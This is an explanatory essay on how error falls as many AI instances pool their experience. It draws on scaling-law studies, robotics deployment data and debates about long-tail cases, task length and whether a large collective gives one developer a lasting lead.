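# Diminishing returns to pooled experience in large collectives of AI instances

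## How error falls as experience grows

Many copies of one AI system can run at the same time, and their developer can use what each copy learns to improve all of them. Suppose a firm runs a thousand copies of an AI consultant. Each copy works for its own clients, makes its own mistakes and sends a record of its work to the firm, which trains the shared model on all the records. If the firm added another thousand copies, they would serve clients as well as the first thousand, and their fees alone might justify them. But the model would probably learn less from the new copies, since much of what they run into would resemble what the first thousand had already met. The firm would also have to collect, check and train on twice as many records.

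The same question comes up in arguments over whether a developer running very many copies of one AI would outperform its rivals. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes agents that do jobs and bring their lessons back to a "hive mind model", an idea he credits to Beren Millidge. Patel expects learning on the job to be the main driver of progress after human-level AI, but he doubts it would give the first developer a runaway lead.

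An *instance* is one running copy of an AI system. *Pooled experience* is experience from many instances, combined to improve a model or memory that they all use. The value of a larger pool depends on how quickly error falls as the pool grows, which machine-learning researchers have been measuring for nearly a decade.

### The power law

One formula fits a large share of those measurements:

L(D) = E + B·D^(−β)

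D is the amount of experience, measured in a unit that suits the task, such as words of text, hours of robot operation, or finished consulting jobs. L(D) is the error that remains after training on that much experience. Researchers usually measure it as a *loss*, which is low when the model gave a high probability to what came next. E is the *irreducible error*, the part that remains however much experience is added. If a client decides by tossing a coin, no amount of experience with past clients will help the consultant predict the decision. The rest, B·D^(−β), is the *reducible error*. B is its size at one unit of experience, and the *exponent* β sets how fast it shrinks as D grows. The reducible error follows a *power law*, meaning that it is proportional to D raised to a fixed negative power.

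Moving E to the left-hand side and taking logarithms gives

log(L − E) = log B − β·log D

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −β. On axes where each step multiplies the quantity by ten, reducible error therefore falls along a straight line, and a researcher can train on small datasets, draw the line and extend it to larger ones. The extension carries some risk. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which sets out a theory of deep learning, treats the law as a local empirical model, because the slope can change from one experimental regime to another.

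The *marginal value* of an instance is the improvement due to its experience, with all else fixed. For a small addition to the pool, the derivative of the formula gives the improvement per unit of experience:

β·B·D^(−β−1)

This equals β times the reducible error, divided by D. If the consultants have pooled a thousand equal contributions and the exponent is 0.28, contribution 1,001 removes about 0.28/1,000, or roughly 0.03%, of the reducible error. After two thousand contributions, the next one removes half that percentage of a smaller reducible error.

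Doubling the size of the pool from D to 2D multiplies reducible error by 2^(−β), whatever D is. Going from one thousand instances to two thousand therefore removes the same share of the remaining reducible error as going from one to two, but requires a thousand extra instances instead of one.

| Exponent β | Reducible error that one doubling removes | Experience needed to halve reducible error |
|---|---|---|
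| 0.095 | 6.4% | about 1,500 times as much |
| 0.28 | 17.6% | about 12 times as much |
| 0.5 | 29.3% | 4 times as much |
| 1 | 50% | 2 times as much |

The upper two rows come from experiments on language models. The lower two are the speeds that theory led researchers to expect. For example, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) derives an exponent of 1 for a learner that estimates a table of probabilities by counting how often each event occurs.

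### What researchers have measured

In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at the Chinese technology company Baidu measured how error falls with more training data in several domains. In each domain, they trained models on subsets of increasing size, starting at around a thousandth of the data and roughly doubling at each step. They searched for the best model at each size and scored every model on the same held-out examples. Error followed a power law in all the domains. The exponent was 0.066 for language models that predict words, a little over 0.09 for those that predict characters, and about 0.13 for translation, 0.30 for speech recognition and 0.35 for image classification. All of these are below the 0.5 or 1 that earlier theory had predicted.

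In these experiments, better architectures lowered the whole line but did not change its slope. For the owner of the consultants, that would mean that a better model design improves every copy but does not increase the share of the error that the next doubling of experience removes. The slope did change with the scoring method. On the same images, the exponent was 0.31 when only the classifier's first guess counted and 0.49 when any of its first five guesses could be correct. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, concludes more generally that an exponent reflects how researchers measure as well as the family of models.

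Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, turned to the transformer, the architecture on which most large language models now rest. Their datasets ran from 22 million to 23 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and they reported that loss falls in proportion to D^(−0.095), close to what Hestness and colleagues had found for characters. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted a formula with a separate term for the size of the model:

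L = E + A/P^α + B/D^β

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. The fit gave E = 1.69 and β = 0.28. Each doubling of experience now seemed to reduce error nearly three times as much as before.

Most of the gap between the two exponents arises because only one formula includes a floor. Kaplan and colleagues' formula for data has no floor term E, although they acknowledged that loss must flatten out before it reaches zero. Their 0.095 therefore describes the fall of the whole loss, while Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.28 describes the fall of the reducible part alone. For a model so large that the term for its size vanishes, the 2022 formula gives a loss of about 5.0 at 22 million tokens and about 2.15 at 23 billion. A power law with no floor, drawn through those two points, has an exponent of about 0.12, which is near 0.095. An exact match was unlikely because the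 two groups used different text and training methods.

Barkeshli and colleagues say that leaving out the floor can make an exponent less than half its proper size. Because of the floor, the total loss plotted on logarithmic axes should curve towards E, so a straight line fits it poorly. Leaving out the floor also affects exponents measured against computing power. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, compare an exponent of 0.057 from the 2020 study with one of 0.178 from the 2022 study. They attribute the difference partly to the missing floor, and also to the earlier study's small models and incomplete parameter count. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) also gives the floor as the explanation.

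The exponent of 0.28 is probably too low. Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), reconstructed part of the 2022 data and disputed the confidence intervals around the original fit. Their corrected exponent, which Pearce and Song quote, is 0.366. Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the same data and got 0.37. When they let the exponent vary with model size, it ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, and it averaged 0.51 in their own experiments with small two-layer transformers. At 0.37, one doubling of experience removes about 23% of reducible error, and halving that error takes six or seven times the experience, not the 12 times in the table. Small differences in the fitted exponent therefore change the estimate considerably.

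Recent numbers from outside language are scattered. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) reports a data exponent of about 0.57 over 22 training runs for a model of gene activity in single cells, but warns that a narrow range of dataset sizes leaves the exponent almost undetermined. In robotics, *Mind to Hand* (2025) fitted the data-only formula to a control model of fixed size, and the predictions closely matched the observed losses. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* reports that power laws also describe models that imitate recorded behaviour or predict how their surroundings will change, but that the coefficients depend heavily on the task, the architecture and how the data is split into tokens. Researchers still dispute why error follows a power law. Some trace the exponent to the statistics of the data, as *Deriving Neural Scaling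 Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) does for text.

### Loss and useful work

The owner of the consultants sells finished jobs, and a given fall in loss does not always improve those jobs by the same amount. Robotics researchers often measure task success directly, and the gains per doubling of data tend to be small. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025), a robot model scored 0.47 out of 1 after training on 100,000 demonstrations, 0.53 after 250,000 and 0.58 after a million. The gap to a perfect score shrank from 0.53 to 0.42 over a tenfold increase in data, which gives an exponent of about 0.1, or a reduction of about 7% in the gap per doubling. This calculation assumes that a perfect score is attainable. If the robot cannot do some of the tasks with any amount of data, the reducible gap is smaller and the true exponent is higher, for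 the same reason as in the language studies.

*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) fits a logarithmic curve, rather than a power law, to the success rate of a robot model trained on first-person recordings of people at work. In simulation, the rate rose from 71.2% with 100 hours of recordings to 80.0% with 10,000. On the fitted curve, each doubling of hours adds about 1.3 percentage points, whereas under a power law each doubling would add fewer points than the last. The gain per doubling must eventually shrink, since the rate can't exceed 100%, but the two shapes are hard to tell apart over the range tested.

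A third shape comes from ByteDance, whose *EdgeBench* (2026) followed AI agents for about 38,000 hours on 134 long tasks in software, science, mathematics and other fields. Averaged over all the tasks, scores traced an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of time:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^k)

S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time at which the agent reaches half of it, and k sets the steepness. Each doubling of time adds more points than the last until t_mid, and fewer after that. Far beyond t_mid, the distance to the ceiling shrinks as a power law with exponent k. A collective early on such a curve could see rising returns to doubling for a while, even if its loss were following an ordinary power law. The experiment timed single agents on single tasks, so it is at best an analogy for pooled lessons. The average curve was also smoother than the results for individual tasks, which showed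 long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and occasional setbacks. A firm whose instances do only a few kinds of work should expect something similar.

### From data to instances

All these studies vary the amount of data, and the owner of the consultants controls the number of copies. If N instances each contribute d units of experience, then D = N·d, and

L(N) = E + B·(N·d)^(−β)

Doubling the number of instances then has the same effect as doubling the data, so the table above applies unchanged. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) uses this arrangement with fleets of up to 96 robots, each collecting experience for the same length of time.

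A higher exponent makes error fall faster, but it can also leave less for a second thousand instances to remove. Suppose the reducible error at one instance is 100 for every value of the exponent β. With β at 0.095, a thousand instances reduce it to about 52, and a second thousand remove another 3.3. With β at 0.28, the first thousand leave 14.5 and the second remove 2.5. With β at 0.5, the figures are 3.2 and 0.9. With β at 1, the first thousand leave only 0.1, and the second remove half of that. When learning is fast, the early instances remove most of the error, whereas slow learning leaves much more to remove but requires many more instances for each further reduction.

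Writing D as N·d assumes that every instance contributes the same amount of experience and that all of it is equally informative. *Physical AI* argues that robot recordings are highly correlated, so much of a robot dataset behaves like repeated data. Similarly, if the second thousand consultants mostly see the same kinds of client with the same kinds of problem as the first, the pool doubles in size but its information grows by much less. How often they meet cases that no earlier copy has met depends on the *long tail*, the many situations that are each rare but together make up a large share of what instances meet.

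Splitting experience among instances can also make it less useful. *EdgeBench* found that an agent that keeps working with its accumulated experience does better than a series of independent restarts. A thousand instances working for an hour each can match one instance working for a thousand hours only if pooling passes on what each one learns.

The model must also be large enough to hold what the pool contains. In the speech experiments of Hestness and colleagues, a network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million stopped at around 860. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, more data shrinks only the last term and leaves A/P^α unchanged. For their model Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the fitted constants attribute about 0.09 of the loss to limited size and about 0.14 to limited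 data, on top of the floor of 1.69. Doubling the data would cut the loss by about 0.025. Depending on what the owner can change, the relevant figure is the cut as a share of the data term (18%), of everything above the floor (11%) or of the total loss (a little over 1%).

Training compute has to grow with the pool. A common approximation is 6·P·D arithmetic operations for a model with P parameters trained on D tokens, so twice the experience takes twice the compute at the same model size. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best way to use a larger compute budget is to increase model size and data in equal proportion. An owner who followed that rule would double the model along with the experience and need four times as much training compute.

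The *pooling overhead* is the cost of collecting, filtering and training on shared experience and sending the result back to the instances. In robotics it also includes robot time, operators and resetting equipment between attempts, which *Physical AI* notes never appear in the figure for training compute. The *teamwork overhead* is the cost of communication between instances working on a joint task. It is very small for a thousand consultants who each have a separate client, but if all of them worked on one client's merger, they might spend much of their time messaging each other. These two overheads and the value of the error removed determine the *break-even size*, the number of instances beyond which another doubling costs more than its added experience is worth.

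## The view that added instances soon teach too little

Patel suspects that later instances will see little that earlier ones haven't reported, which would make the break-even size small. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he expects each of the first thousand consultant agents to learn a great deal on the job, and each of the next thousand to learn less. He asks whether consulting has so long a tail that the millionth instance would see something very important that the other 999,999 had missed. He writes that he wouldn't be surprised if learning on the job followed a power law in the number of instances.

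Patel offers this as a hunch and has no data for it. If he is right about the power law, though, returns fall steeply. With an exponent of 0.28, the 1,000,000th instance's experience removes about 1/7,000 as much error as the 1,000th instance's.

Some of what an instance learns is also of no use to the others. Patel recalls a dinner at which a biologist described examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that a model could easily be trained to do it. Patel objects that someone would have to build one training pipeline for the way this laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task peculiar to that laboratory. In a later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), he adds that an instance has to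 learn how its organisation fits together and what tends to go wrong there, and that such knowledge does not fit into a shared training run. Mistakes that come from not knowing a particular client are part of the pool's irreducible error.

In the same essay, however, Patel observes that every model that has so far learned successfully from live use has had to learn the same thing across millions of users. His example is Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers and learns from over 400 million requests a day which suggestions they accept. If a model needs that many examples to learn one narrow skill, data from the millionth user is still useful. Patel attributes this need to the way training adjusts a model's parameters, which extracts very little from each example. His doubt about the millionth consultant therefore applies best to a future system that learns quickly, because its first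 few thousand copies would already have learned most of what there was to learn.

### Robots that rarely fail

The roboticist Chris Paxton makes a more specific argument in *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* (2026). To do useful work, a robot usually has to succeed in 97% to 99.9% of its attempts or more. The easiest way to reach that rate is to constrain the task until little about it varies. A robot that succeeds this often seldom meets a new situation, and the data it records on one tightly constrained task helps little with the next.

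As a robot improves, it produces fewer failures to learn from. Paxton describes a Xiaomi robot that inserts self-tapping nuts. Its success rate started at 90.2% and took about four months to reach 98%. A thousand attempts yield 98 failures at 90.2%, 20 at 98%, and one at 99.9%.

A simple model shows how this produces diminishing returns. Suppose a fleet learns only from failures, and each failure removes a fixed fraction c of whatever failure rate p remains. A failure occurs in a share p of attempts, so over n attempts

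dp/dn = −c·p², which gives p(n) = p₀ / (1 + c·p₀·n)

where p₀ is the failure rate at the start. When n is large, p is close to 1/(c·n), a power law with an exponent of 1. Returns diminish here even though every failure is as instructive as the one before, just because a better robot fails less often. An exponent of 1 is fast by the standards of the measurements above, and real fleets will probably do worse. Paxton notes that it often takes a lot of data from one rare case to fix that case.

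Paxton also explains why lessons transfer so poorly between tasks. Describing the position of a two-armed mobile robot and its grippers takes 18 numbers, plus six more for each object it handles. If each number can take only ten values, a scene with one object has 10^24 possible states and a scene with five has 10^48, which is approaching the number of atoms on Earth. As he acknowledges, most of those states will never matter to any robot, so the count shows that exhaustive exploration is impossible but not how much exploration a robot needs. In assembly-line jobs such as inserting a plug, by contrast, engineers can cover nearly all the relevant states before the robot starts work, so adding ten thousand robots would yield almost no new information.

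Paxton makes an exception for driving, a single task valuable enough to justify collecting data almost without end. Even there, he says, Tesla's millions of miles of recordings did not by themselves produce a driverless taxi, and the company put cars on the road with drivers who could intervene, in effect to collect their corrections. Homes are his other exception, because they supply a steady stream of new situations. Weave Robotics and 1X can have a person remotely take over a household robot when it can't do something, which turns the failure into a demonstration. Paxton thinks this will work but calls it an excruciating way to gather data.

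The number of robots grows every year, and he still expects their combined data to make general-purpose robots possible eventually, even if each deployment adds little. This depends on the robots doing interesting work and their owners sharing the data. So his complaint is mainly about how little variety each robot meets. A shared model could well learn more from a thousand robots in a thousand different workplaces than from a million on identical assembly lines.

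### How steep the curve is

In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord calculates how quickly the resources a language model requires grow as its accuracy rises. He uses the curves that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to language models and defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. The exponent for data is 0.095, so the data required grows as roughly the 11th power of accuracy. The computing power required grows as the 20th power, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much. Ord calls these "extreme diminishing returns" and adds that it is unusual in computer science for the resources a problem requires to grow even as the fourth power of the desired result.

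These powers overstate the problem for reducible error, because the 2020 formula has no floor for irreducible error. With an exponent of 0.28, the data required grows as about the 3.6th power of the improvement in reducible error, and with the corrected value of 0.37 it grows as the 2.7th. That growth is still steep, but much slower than the 11th power. Ord says the 2022 study makes the picture worse because its compute curve bends away from a straight line, but the floor alone would produce such a bend.

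In November 2024 the economist Scott Sumner made a similar case more informally on the website Econlib. He wrote that someone who has absorbed ten well-chosen economics books knows quite a lot of economics, and would probably not know even twice as much after a hundred more. With an exponent of 0.28, eleven times the reading cuts reducible error roughly in half, which happens to agree with his intuition.

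The writer Gwern Branwen replied in the comments that all of this was already known. Researchers had measured the diminishing returns in detail and used the resulting power laws to design their models. "There has never been a time in AI where the returns did not diminish," he wrote. In his view, the important questions are how fast they diminish, why, and how the law for data interacts with the other laws. For example, a developer with more computing power might extract more from each piece of data, so that returns to data fall more slowly. He also suspected that people misunderstood the phrase "more data", which in the field meant something like ten times as much, while an outsider might imagine an extra 10% or 50%.

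Branwen's reply also applies to instances. Developers have spent enormous sums on training with exponents like these, so a power law in the number of instances would not by itself show that a larger collective is a bad investment. Ord accepts part of this. He allows in his essay that financial returns could rise much faster than technical measures of quality, and that marginal financial returns could even increase.

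Ord is sceptical of one piece of evidence for that, however. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), a participant cited OpenAI charts showing the company's compute and revenue both roughly tripling each year. Ord answered that if the compute had caused the revenue, the exponent linking them would be almost exactly 1, which he found hard to believe of anything so messy. He thought revenue was more likely paying for the compute. The owner of the consultants could make the same mistake. Copies and income would rise together because clients pay for copies, whether or not the model had learned anything from the extra work.

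### What a tenfold lead buys

The power law allows a rough check on Patel's conclusion that no developer will run away from the others. Suppose one developer has N instances and its rival has 10N, each contributing d units of experience. The smaller collective's reducible error, divided by the larger one's, is

B·(N·d)^(−β) / [B·(10·N·d)^(−β)] = 10^β

| Exponent β | Smaller collective's reducible error after a tenfold lead (larger = 1) | After a hundredfold lead |
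|---|---|---|
| 0.095 | 1.24 | 1.5 |
| 0.28 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| 0.37 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 |

At the lowest exponent, a rival with a tenth of the instances makes about a quarter more avoidable errors, which it might offset with a better model design or a lower price. At an exponent of 0.5, it makes more than three times as many, which clients with difficult work would probably notice. The diminishing-returns argument is therefore much stronger at the bottom of the measured range than at the top.

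The ratio also matters less when less avoidable error is left. If one instance has a reducible error of 100 and the exponent is 0.28, a collective of 100 has 27.5 left and one of 1,000 has 14.5. A collective of 100,000 has 4.0 left and one of a million has 2.1. The larger collective is still ahead by the same factor, but the gap has shrunk from 13 points to less than 2. Irreducible error also makes the difference smaller as a share of total error. According to the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, training Chinchilla on a tenth of its text would have made its total loss only about 7% higher.

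Diminishing returns do not make catching up any quicker, though. If neither collective changes size, the smaller one needs ten years to gather the experience that the larger one gathers in a year, whatever the exponent. To close the gap sooner, a rival has to add instances, learn more from each one, or get the lessons some other way.

The calculation assumes that the two developers start from nothing, share no experience and learn equally well from equally informative experience. In practice, both would start with a model trained on much the same public text. If that training were worth as much as everything the smaller collective had learned on the job, the ratio at 0.28 would fall from 1.9 to 1.6. But a leader with more varied clients could be further ahead than its tenfold lead implies.

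The lead itself may also change, since a better model attracts more clients and so gains more experience. Suppose the ratio of the two developers' instances settles at the ratio of their reducible errors raised to some power ε, which measures how strongly clients respond to quality. A lead of r then produces an error ratio of r^β, which produces a new lead of r^(β·ε). The lead grows if β·ε is greater than 1 and shrinks if it is less. With β at 0.28, the lead grows only if ε is above about 3.6, so a rival with 10% more reducible error would have to end up with about 30% fewer instances. With β at 0.095, ε would have to exceed 10.5. Patel does not estimate ε, although his conclusion depends on it as much as on the power law.

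He has other reasons to expect a close race. He thinks learning on the job will arrive in stages, with other laboratories soon copying and improving an early version that only partly works, and he expects human-level ability to take another five to ten years. He also notes that earlier feedback loops have done very little to reduce competition, including the one where chat users supply data that improves the product and attracts more users. Something has so far neutralised each developer's advantage, and he suggests it could be poached staff, rumours or reverse engineering.

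Evidence from the past few years supports his view of the competition. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* cites an index of capability that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for about a year. After another model overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed 17 times, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. The count is by model, so some of those changes may be a developer's new model overtaking its own earlier one. Epoch AI also finds that since January 2026 the best models whose parameters anyone can download have trailed the best closed models by four months on average.

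This evidence is less relevant to pooled experience than it seems. Patel himself complains in his essay on learning on the job that laboratories throw away their most valuable data, because a model in use mostly does not learn from its work. If so, the earlier feedback loops were weak, and their failure to produce a lasting leader is a poor guide to what a strong loop would do.

By August 2026 Patel had moved somewhat from his earlier position. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* he expects the returns to being ahead to accelerate once deployment becomes part of training, because the best model will get the most use and feedback. He also thinks that a laboratory which keeps its best model in-house for four months will give up four months of this learning to its competitors. He does not explain how this fits with the falling returns he predicted in December. He also predicts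 that clients will find it hard to switch suppliers, because an AI that has spent months learning how a firm works would have to be replaced by one that starts from nothing. That could keep clients from leaving even if the millionth instance taught the shared model nothing.

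## The view that pooling keeps paying at large numbers

Patel also makes much of the case against his own doubts. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, shortly before asking what the millionth consultant could still learn, he complains that people underestimate human-level AI because they imagine more of what exists today. He wants them to imagine billions of human-like intelligences on a server that can "copy and merge all their learnings", which he expects within a decade or two.

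### One lesson for every copy

A human consultant who works out how to handle an awkward kind of client can teach a few colleagues, but a developer who trains the same lesson into a shared model gives it to every copy, so the lesson is worth more when there are more copies. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel describes the result as one AI learning every job in the world. He thinks it might in effect become a superintelligence quite quickly, even without further improvements to its algorithms.

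Beren Millidge's "hive mind" suggestion is a rough design for such a system. When agents return from their jobs, the developer distils them in batches, training the central model to reproduce what each has learned to do. The agents could be quite specialised, with a common core of reasoning ability and the knowledge each needs for its own job.

Sharing offsets most of the decline in returns that the power law predicts. At an exponent of 0.28, the 1,000,000th instance removes only about 1/7,000 as much error from each copy's work as the 1,000th, but a thousand times as many copies benefit, so the total error it removes is about a seventh as large.

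This assumes that every copy has a use for the lesson. Patel accepts that for common tools such as web browsers, and agrees that it makes sense to train such a skill in once rather than have the model learn it again for each company. He doesn't accept it for the ways of a particular laboratory or firm. Specialisation also limits sharing. If the first thousand instances are consultants and the second thousand are accountants, the consultants' lessons may gain hardly any new users. The accountants would still learn quickly, as the first in their occupation.

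Pooling also requires that instances can pass on what they learn. Patel imagines a student who tries to play the saxophone, writes down what went wrong and hands the notes to the next student, who has never played either. He argues that no student will play well on the first attempt, however many came before. If he is right, shared written advice passes on only some of what instances learn, and the rest has to go into the model's parameters. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* he acknowledges that merging many separately updated versions into one model may be harder than updating a single user's version, although he expects developers to solve the problem.

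In a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected developers to make up for slow learning partly with "learn once deploy many" strategies. A developer can spend far more on teaching one model than anyone would spend on one worker. He put the computation in a human lifetime at perhaps 3×10^23 operations and expected training runs to reach 10^27 soon, which is about 3,300 lifetimes. Spread over a million copies, that is about 1/300 of a lifetime each. He cautioned that if learning from few examples takes a great deal of computing power, even an AI that learns on the job might not improve very fast.

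A shared model is also cheaper to run. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 uses its hardware efficiently only when it produces more than 2,400 pieces of text at once with the same parameters. A person running one conversation at a time on a private version of the model might need over 100 times as much computing power for the same output. So only large organisations could efficiently run the alternative to pooling, a separately trained model for each client.

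### Rare cases that matter

A reader replied to Patel that consulting might not have a very long tail, but that AI research and even physical jobs probably do. The reader thought that even the billionth copy of a researcher would see important things that the other 999,999,999 had missed. The reader gave no data but linked to *Value of the Long Tail*, a LessWrong post that explains why rare cases can account for most of the value of automating a job.

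The post describes a self-driving car that needs a human to prevent an accident on one trip in a hundred. Its author guesses that such a car has less than 10%, and perhaps less than 1%, of the value of a car that needs no driver, because somebody still has to sit behind the wheel. The author had seen the same problem at a mortgage start-up. The company judged, correctly, that it could automate about 90% of the conditions for approving a loan, weighted by how often they came up. But most loans had something odd about them, such as alimony income, a half-finished roof repair or a former spouse on the title. Each oddity was rare, but together they meant that most applications still needed a human, so the company couldn't offer instant approval.

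This can make later improvements worth more than earlier ones. Suppose a loan has 20 conditions and the software handles each correctly with the same probability, independently of the others. At 90% per condition, it completes 12% of loans without help. That rises to 82% at 99% per condition and 98% at 99.9%. The second tenfold cut in error is worth much less than the first, but a firm at 90% still needs help with 88% of its loans. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.28, going from 90% to 99% takes about 3,700 times as much experience, or about 500 times as much with the corrected exponent of 0.37. A firm at 90% could therefore want a very large collective.

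According to the post, the trouble arises mainly in jobs where a human can't easily step in, either because there is no time or because the human would first have to understand the whole case. A consultant who can ask a human partner an odd question and wait until the next morning for an answer loses little. A commenter on the post points out that an automated car need not be perfect, as long as it makes the same kinds of mistakes as human drivers, but far fewer of them.

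The reader's claim about the billionth researcher treats seeing something new as the same thing as teaching the others something useful. Suppose one copy in a billion meets a certain situation in a given year. In a collective of a billion, the lesson will probably help about one copy the next year, so sharing it adds almost nothing. Rare situations are worth learning from when they have enough in common that a lesson from one applies to others, or when there are so many that together they make up a good part of the work.

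Research is different because other copies can use a discovery without meeting the situation that led to it. If one copy finds a cheaper way to train models, every copy benefits. The reply is therefore more convincing about researchers than about physical jobs, although a billion researchers would also duplicate much of each other's work. The amount left for a late instance to find depends on how quickly rare cases thin out.

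A follow-up post, *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, argues that fixing problems as they come up cannot unlock most of the value when that value is in the tail. This would undermine the whole argument, because pooled experience is largely a way of fixing problems as they come up. But a big collective runs into problems much sooner than a single system does. A problem that arises once in a million working days comes up about once a day among a million instances, and one fix can then protect them all. A problem a thousand times rarer would take the same collective nearly three years to encounter, which is a reason to want more instances. The objection holds where the first occurrence does irreparable damage, as in the post's example of a fire insurance company facing an extreme disaster.

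### Small gains on long tasks

One mistake can ruin a long piece of work, so a small fall in the error rate might be worth more than it appears. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) makes this case for scaling language models in general. It notes that employers often pay people for their time, so the length of task an agent can finish may be a better guide to its economic value than its score on a short test.

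Suppose each step of a task fails with probability e, independently of the others, and any failure ruins the task. The agent then completes n steps with probability (1 − e)^n. Setting this equal to one half gives the length of task that it completes half the time:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − e) ≈ 0.69/e

At an error rate of 1% the agent gets through about 69 steps, and at 0.1% about 690. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.5% adds half a percentage point of accuracy, and cutting it again to 0.25% adds only a quarter of a point, but each cut doubles the length of task the agent can complete. Task length can therefore grow exponentially even as the gains in accuracy shrink.

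However, each of those cuts halves the error, and under a power law every halving requires multiplying experience by the same large factor. Suppose the error e falls as the pool size raised to the power −β, with no irreducible part. Task length then grows as the pool size raised to the power β, so gains from reliability alone still follow a power law. At β = 0.095, doubling the pool removes 6.4% of e and lengthens the task by only 6.8%. The task lengthens by 21% at β = 0.28 and by 29% at β = 0.37.

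Irreducible error reduces the gain further. If e is 1% and half of it is irreducible, doubling experience at an exponent of 0.28 lengthens the task by less than 10%, and more experience can never extend it past about 139 steps.

The decline is less steep when counted in steps instead of errors. With an exponent of 0.28, the 1,000,000th instance adds about 1/145 as many steps to what each copy can do as the 1,000th did, whereas it removes about 1/7,000 as much error. If all the copies use the lesson, the 1,000,000th instance adds about seven times as many steps across the collective as the 1,000th did. That would be an increasing return, and it is probably the strongest case for pooling at very large numbers. It holds only if all the step error is reducible and clients value each extra step as much as the last.

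#### When the failure rate changes during a task

The formula also assumes that e is the same at every step. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tests this on 10,664 runs by AI agents. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the best fit was a curve in which success falls by a constant proportion with each unit of length. In the other eight, performance had a threshold or a cliff, with strong models staying almost perfect up to some critical length.

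Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy declines over the course of a long task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first step, but by the fifteenth even the best model in that experiment had made an error in more than half its runs. The models did worse as the text they were working from got longer, and worse still when the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. The planted mistakes did not have this effect on models that reason before answering.

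A common model of a changing failure rate gives the probability of getting through t steps as exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the scale. The rate is constant if k = 1, falls during the task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. If pooled experience cuts the rate by the same proportion throughout the task, the task length grows as the pool raised to the power β/k, so it grows faster when k is below 1 than when the rate is constant.

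Researchers disagree about k. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant failure rate (k = 1) fitted results from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, recounts that a later analysis by Hamilton put k between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and that Ord gave up the constant rate. With those values, the 6.4% cut in error lengthens the tasks agents can complete by 8% to 12% instead of 6.8%.

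But Zhao proves that such curves cannot establish that the rate falls within tasks, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant or even a rising rate, can produce the same curve. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. In one release of METR's data they suggest a rising rate for all five frontier models, under assumptions that the data cannot verify, while in a later release the result depends on how METR obtained its human times. Zhao warns that the apparent rise may only reflect how loosely human time measures difficulty. If k were 2, the same cut in error would lengthen tasks by only about 3%. The power law holds for all of these values of k, though its exponent changes a good deal.

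#### When clients require a success rate

Few clients would accept a consultant who finishes the job half the time. Ord calculates that if an agent fails at a constant rate during a task, the tasks it completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. For 90% success they are about a seventh as long, and for 99% about a seventieth. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR found a larger drop, with tasks completed 80% of the time only a quarter to a sixth as long as those completed half the time.

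A small gain can be decisive when a client requires a minimum success rate. Suppose a client wants 99% success on jobs of 100 steps, and the consultants' error rate is 0.0105% per step. They succeed 98.96% of the time and do not get the contract. Removing 6.4% of the error would raise their success rate to 99.02%, and they would get it. If their error rate were 0.02%, the same improvement would earn them nothing. They would have to halve their error, which takes 12 times the experience even at an exponent of 0.28. The value of many doublings of experience therefore arrives all at once, with the doubling that crosses the threshold. If a firm had thousands of clients with different thresholds, each doubling would cross a few of them, and the firm's returns would look smooth again.

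A large collective still has much to gain when tasks demand high reliability. An agent that now completes a task half the time needs about a seventieth of its present error rate to complete it 99% of the time. That takes roughly 100,000 times the experience at an exponent of 0.37, and nearly four million times at 0.28. Whether that much experience is worth getting depends on its cost.

### Experience as a by-product

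In Millidge's picture, the agents learn while doing jobs that already generate value. A firm that deploys an AI consultant because a client will pay for it gets the experience as a by-product. If a copy costs $100 a day to run and earns $110, its earnings already cover the cost of running it. If pooling what it learns costs another $2 a day, pooling is worthwhile as long as the lessons are worth more than that.

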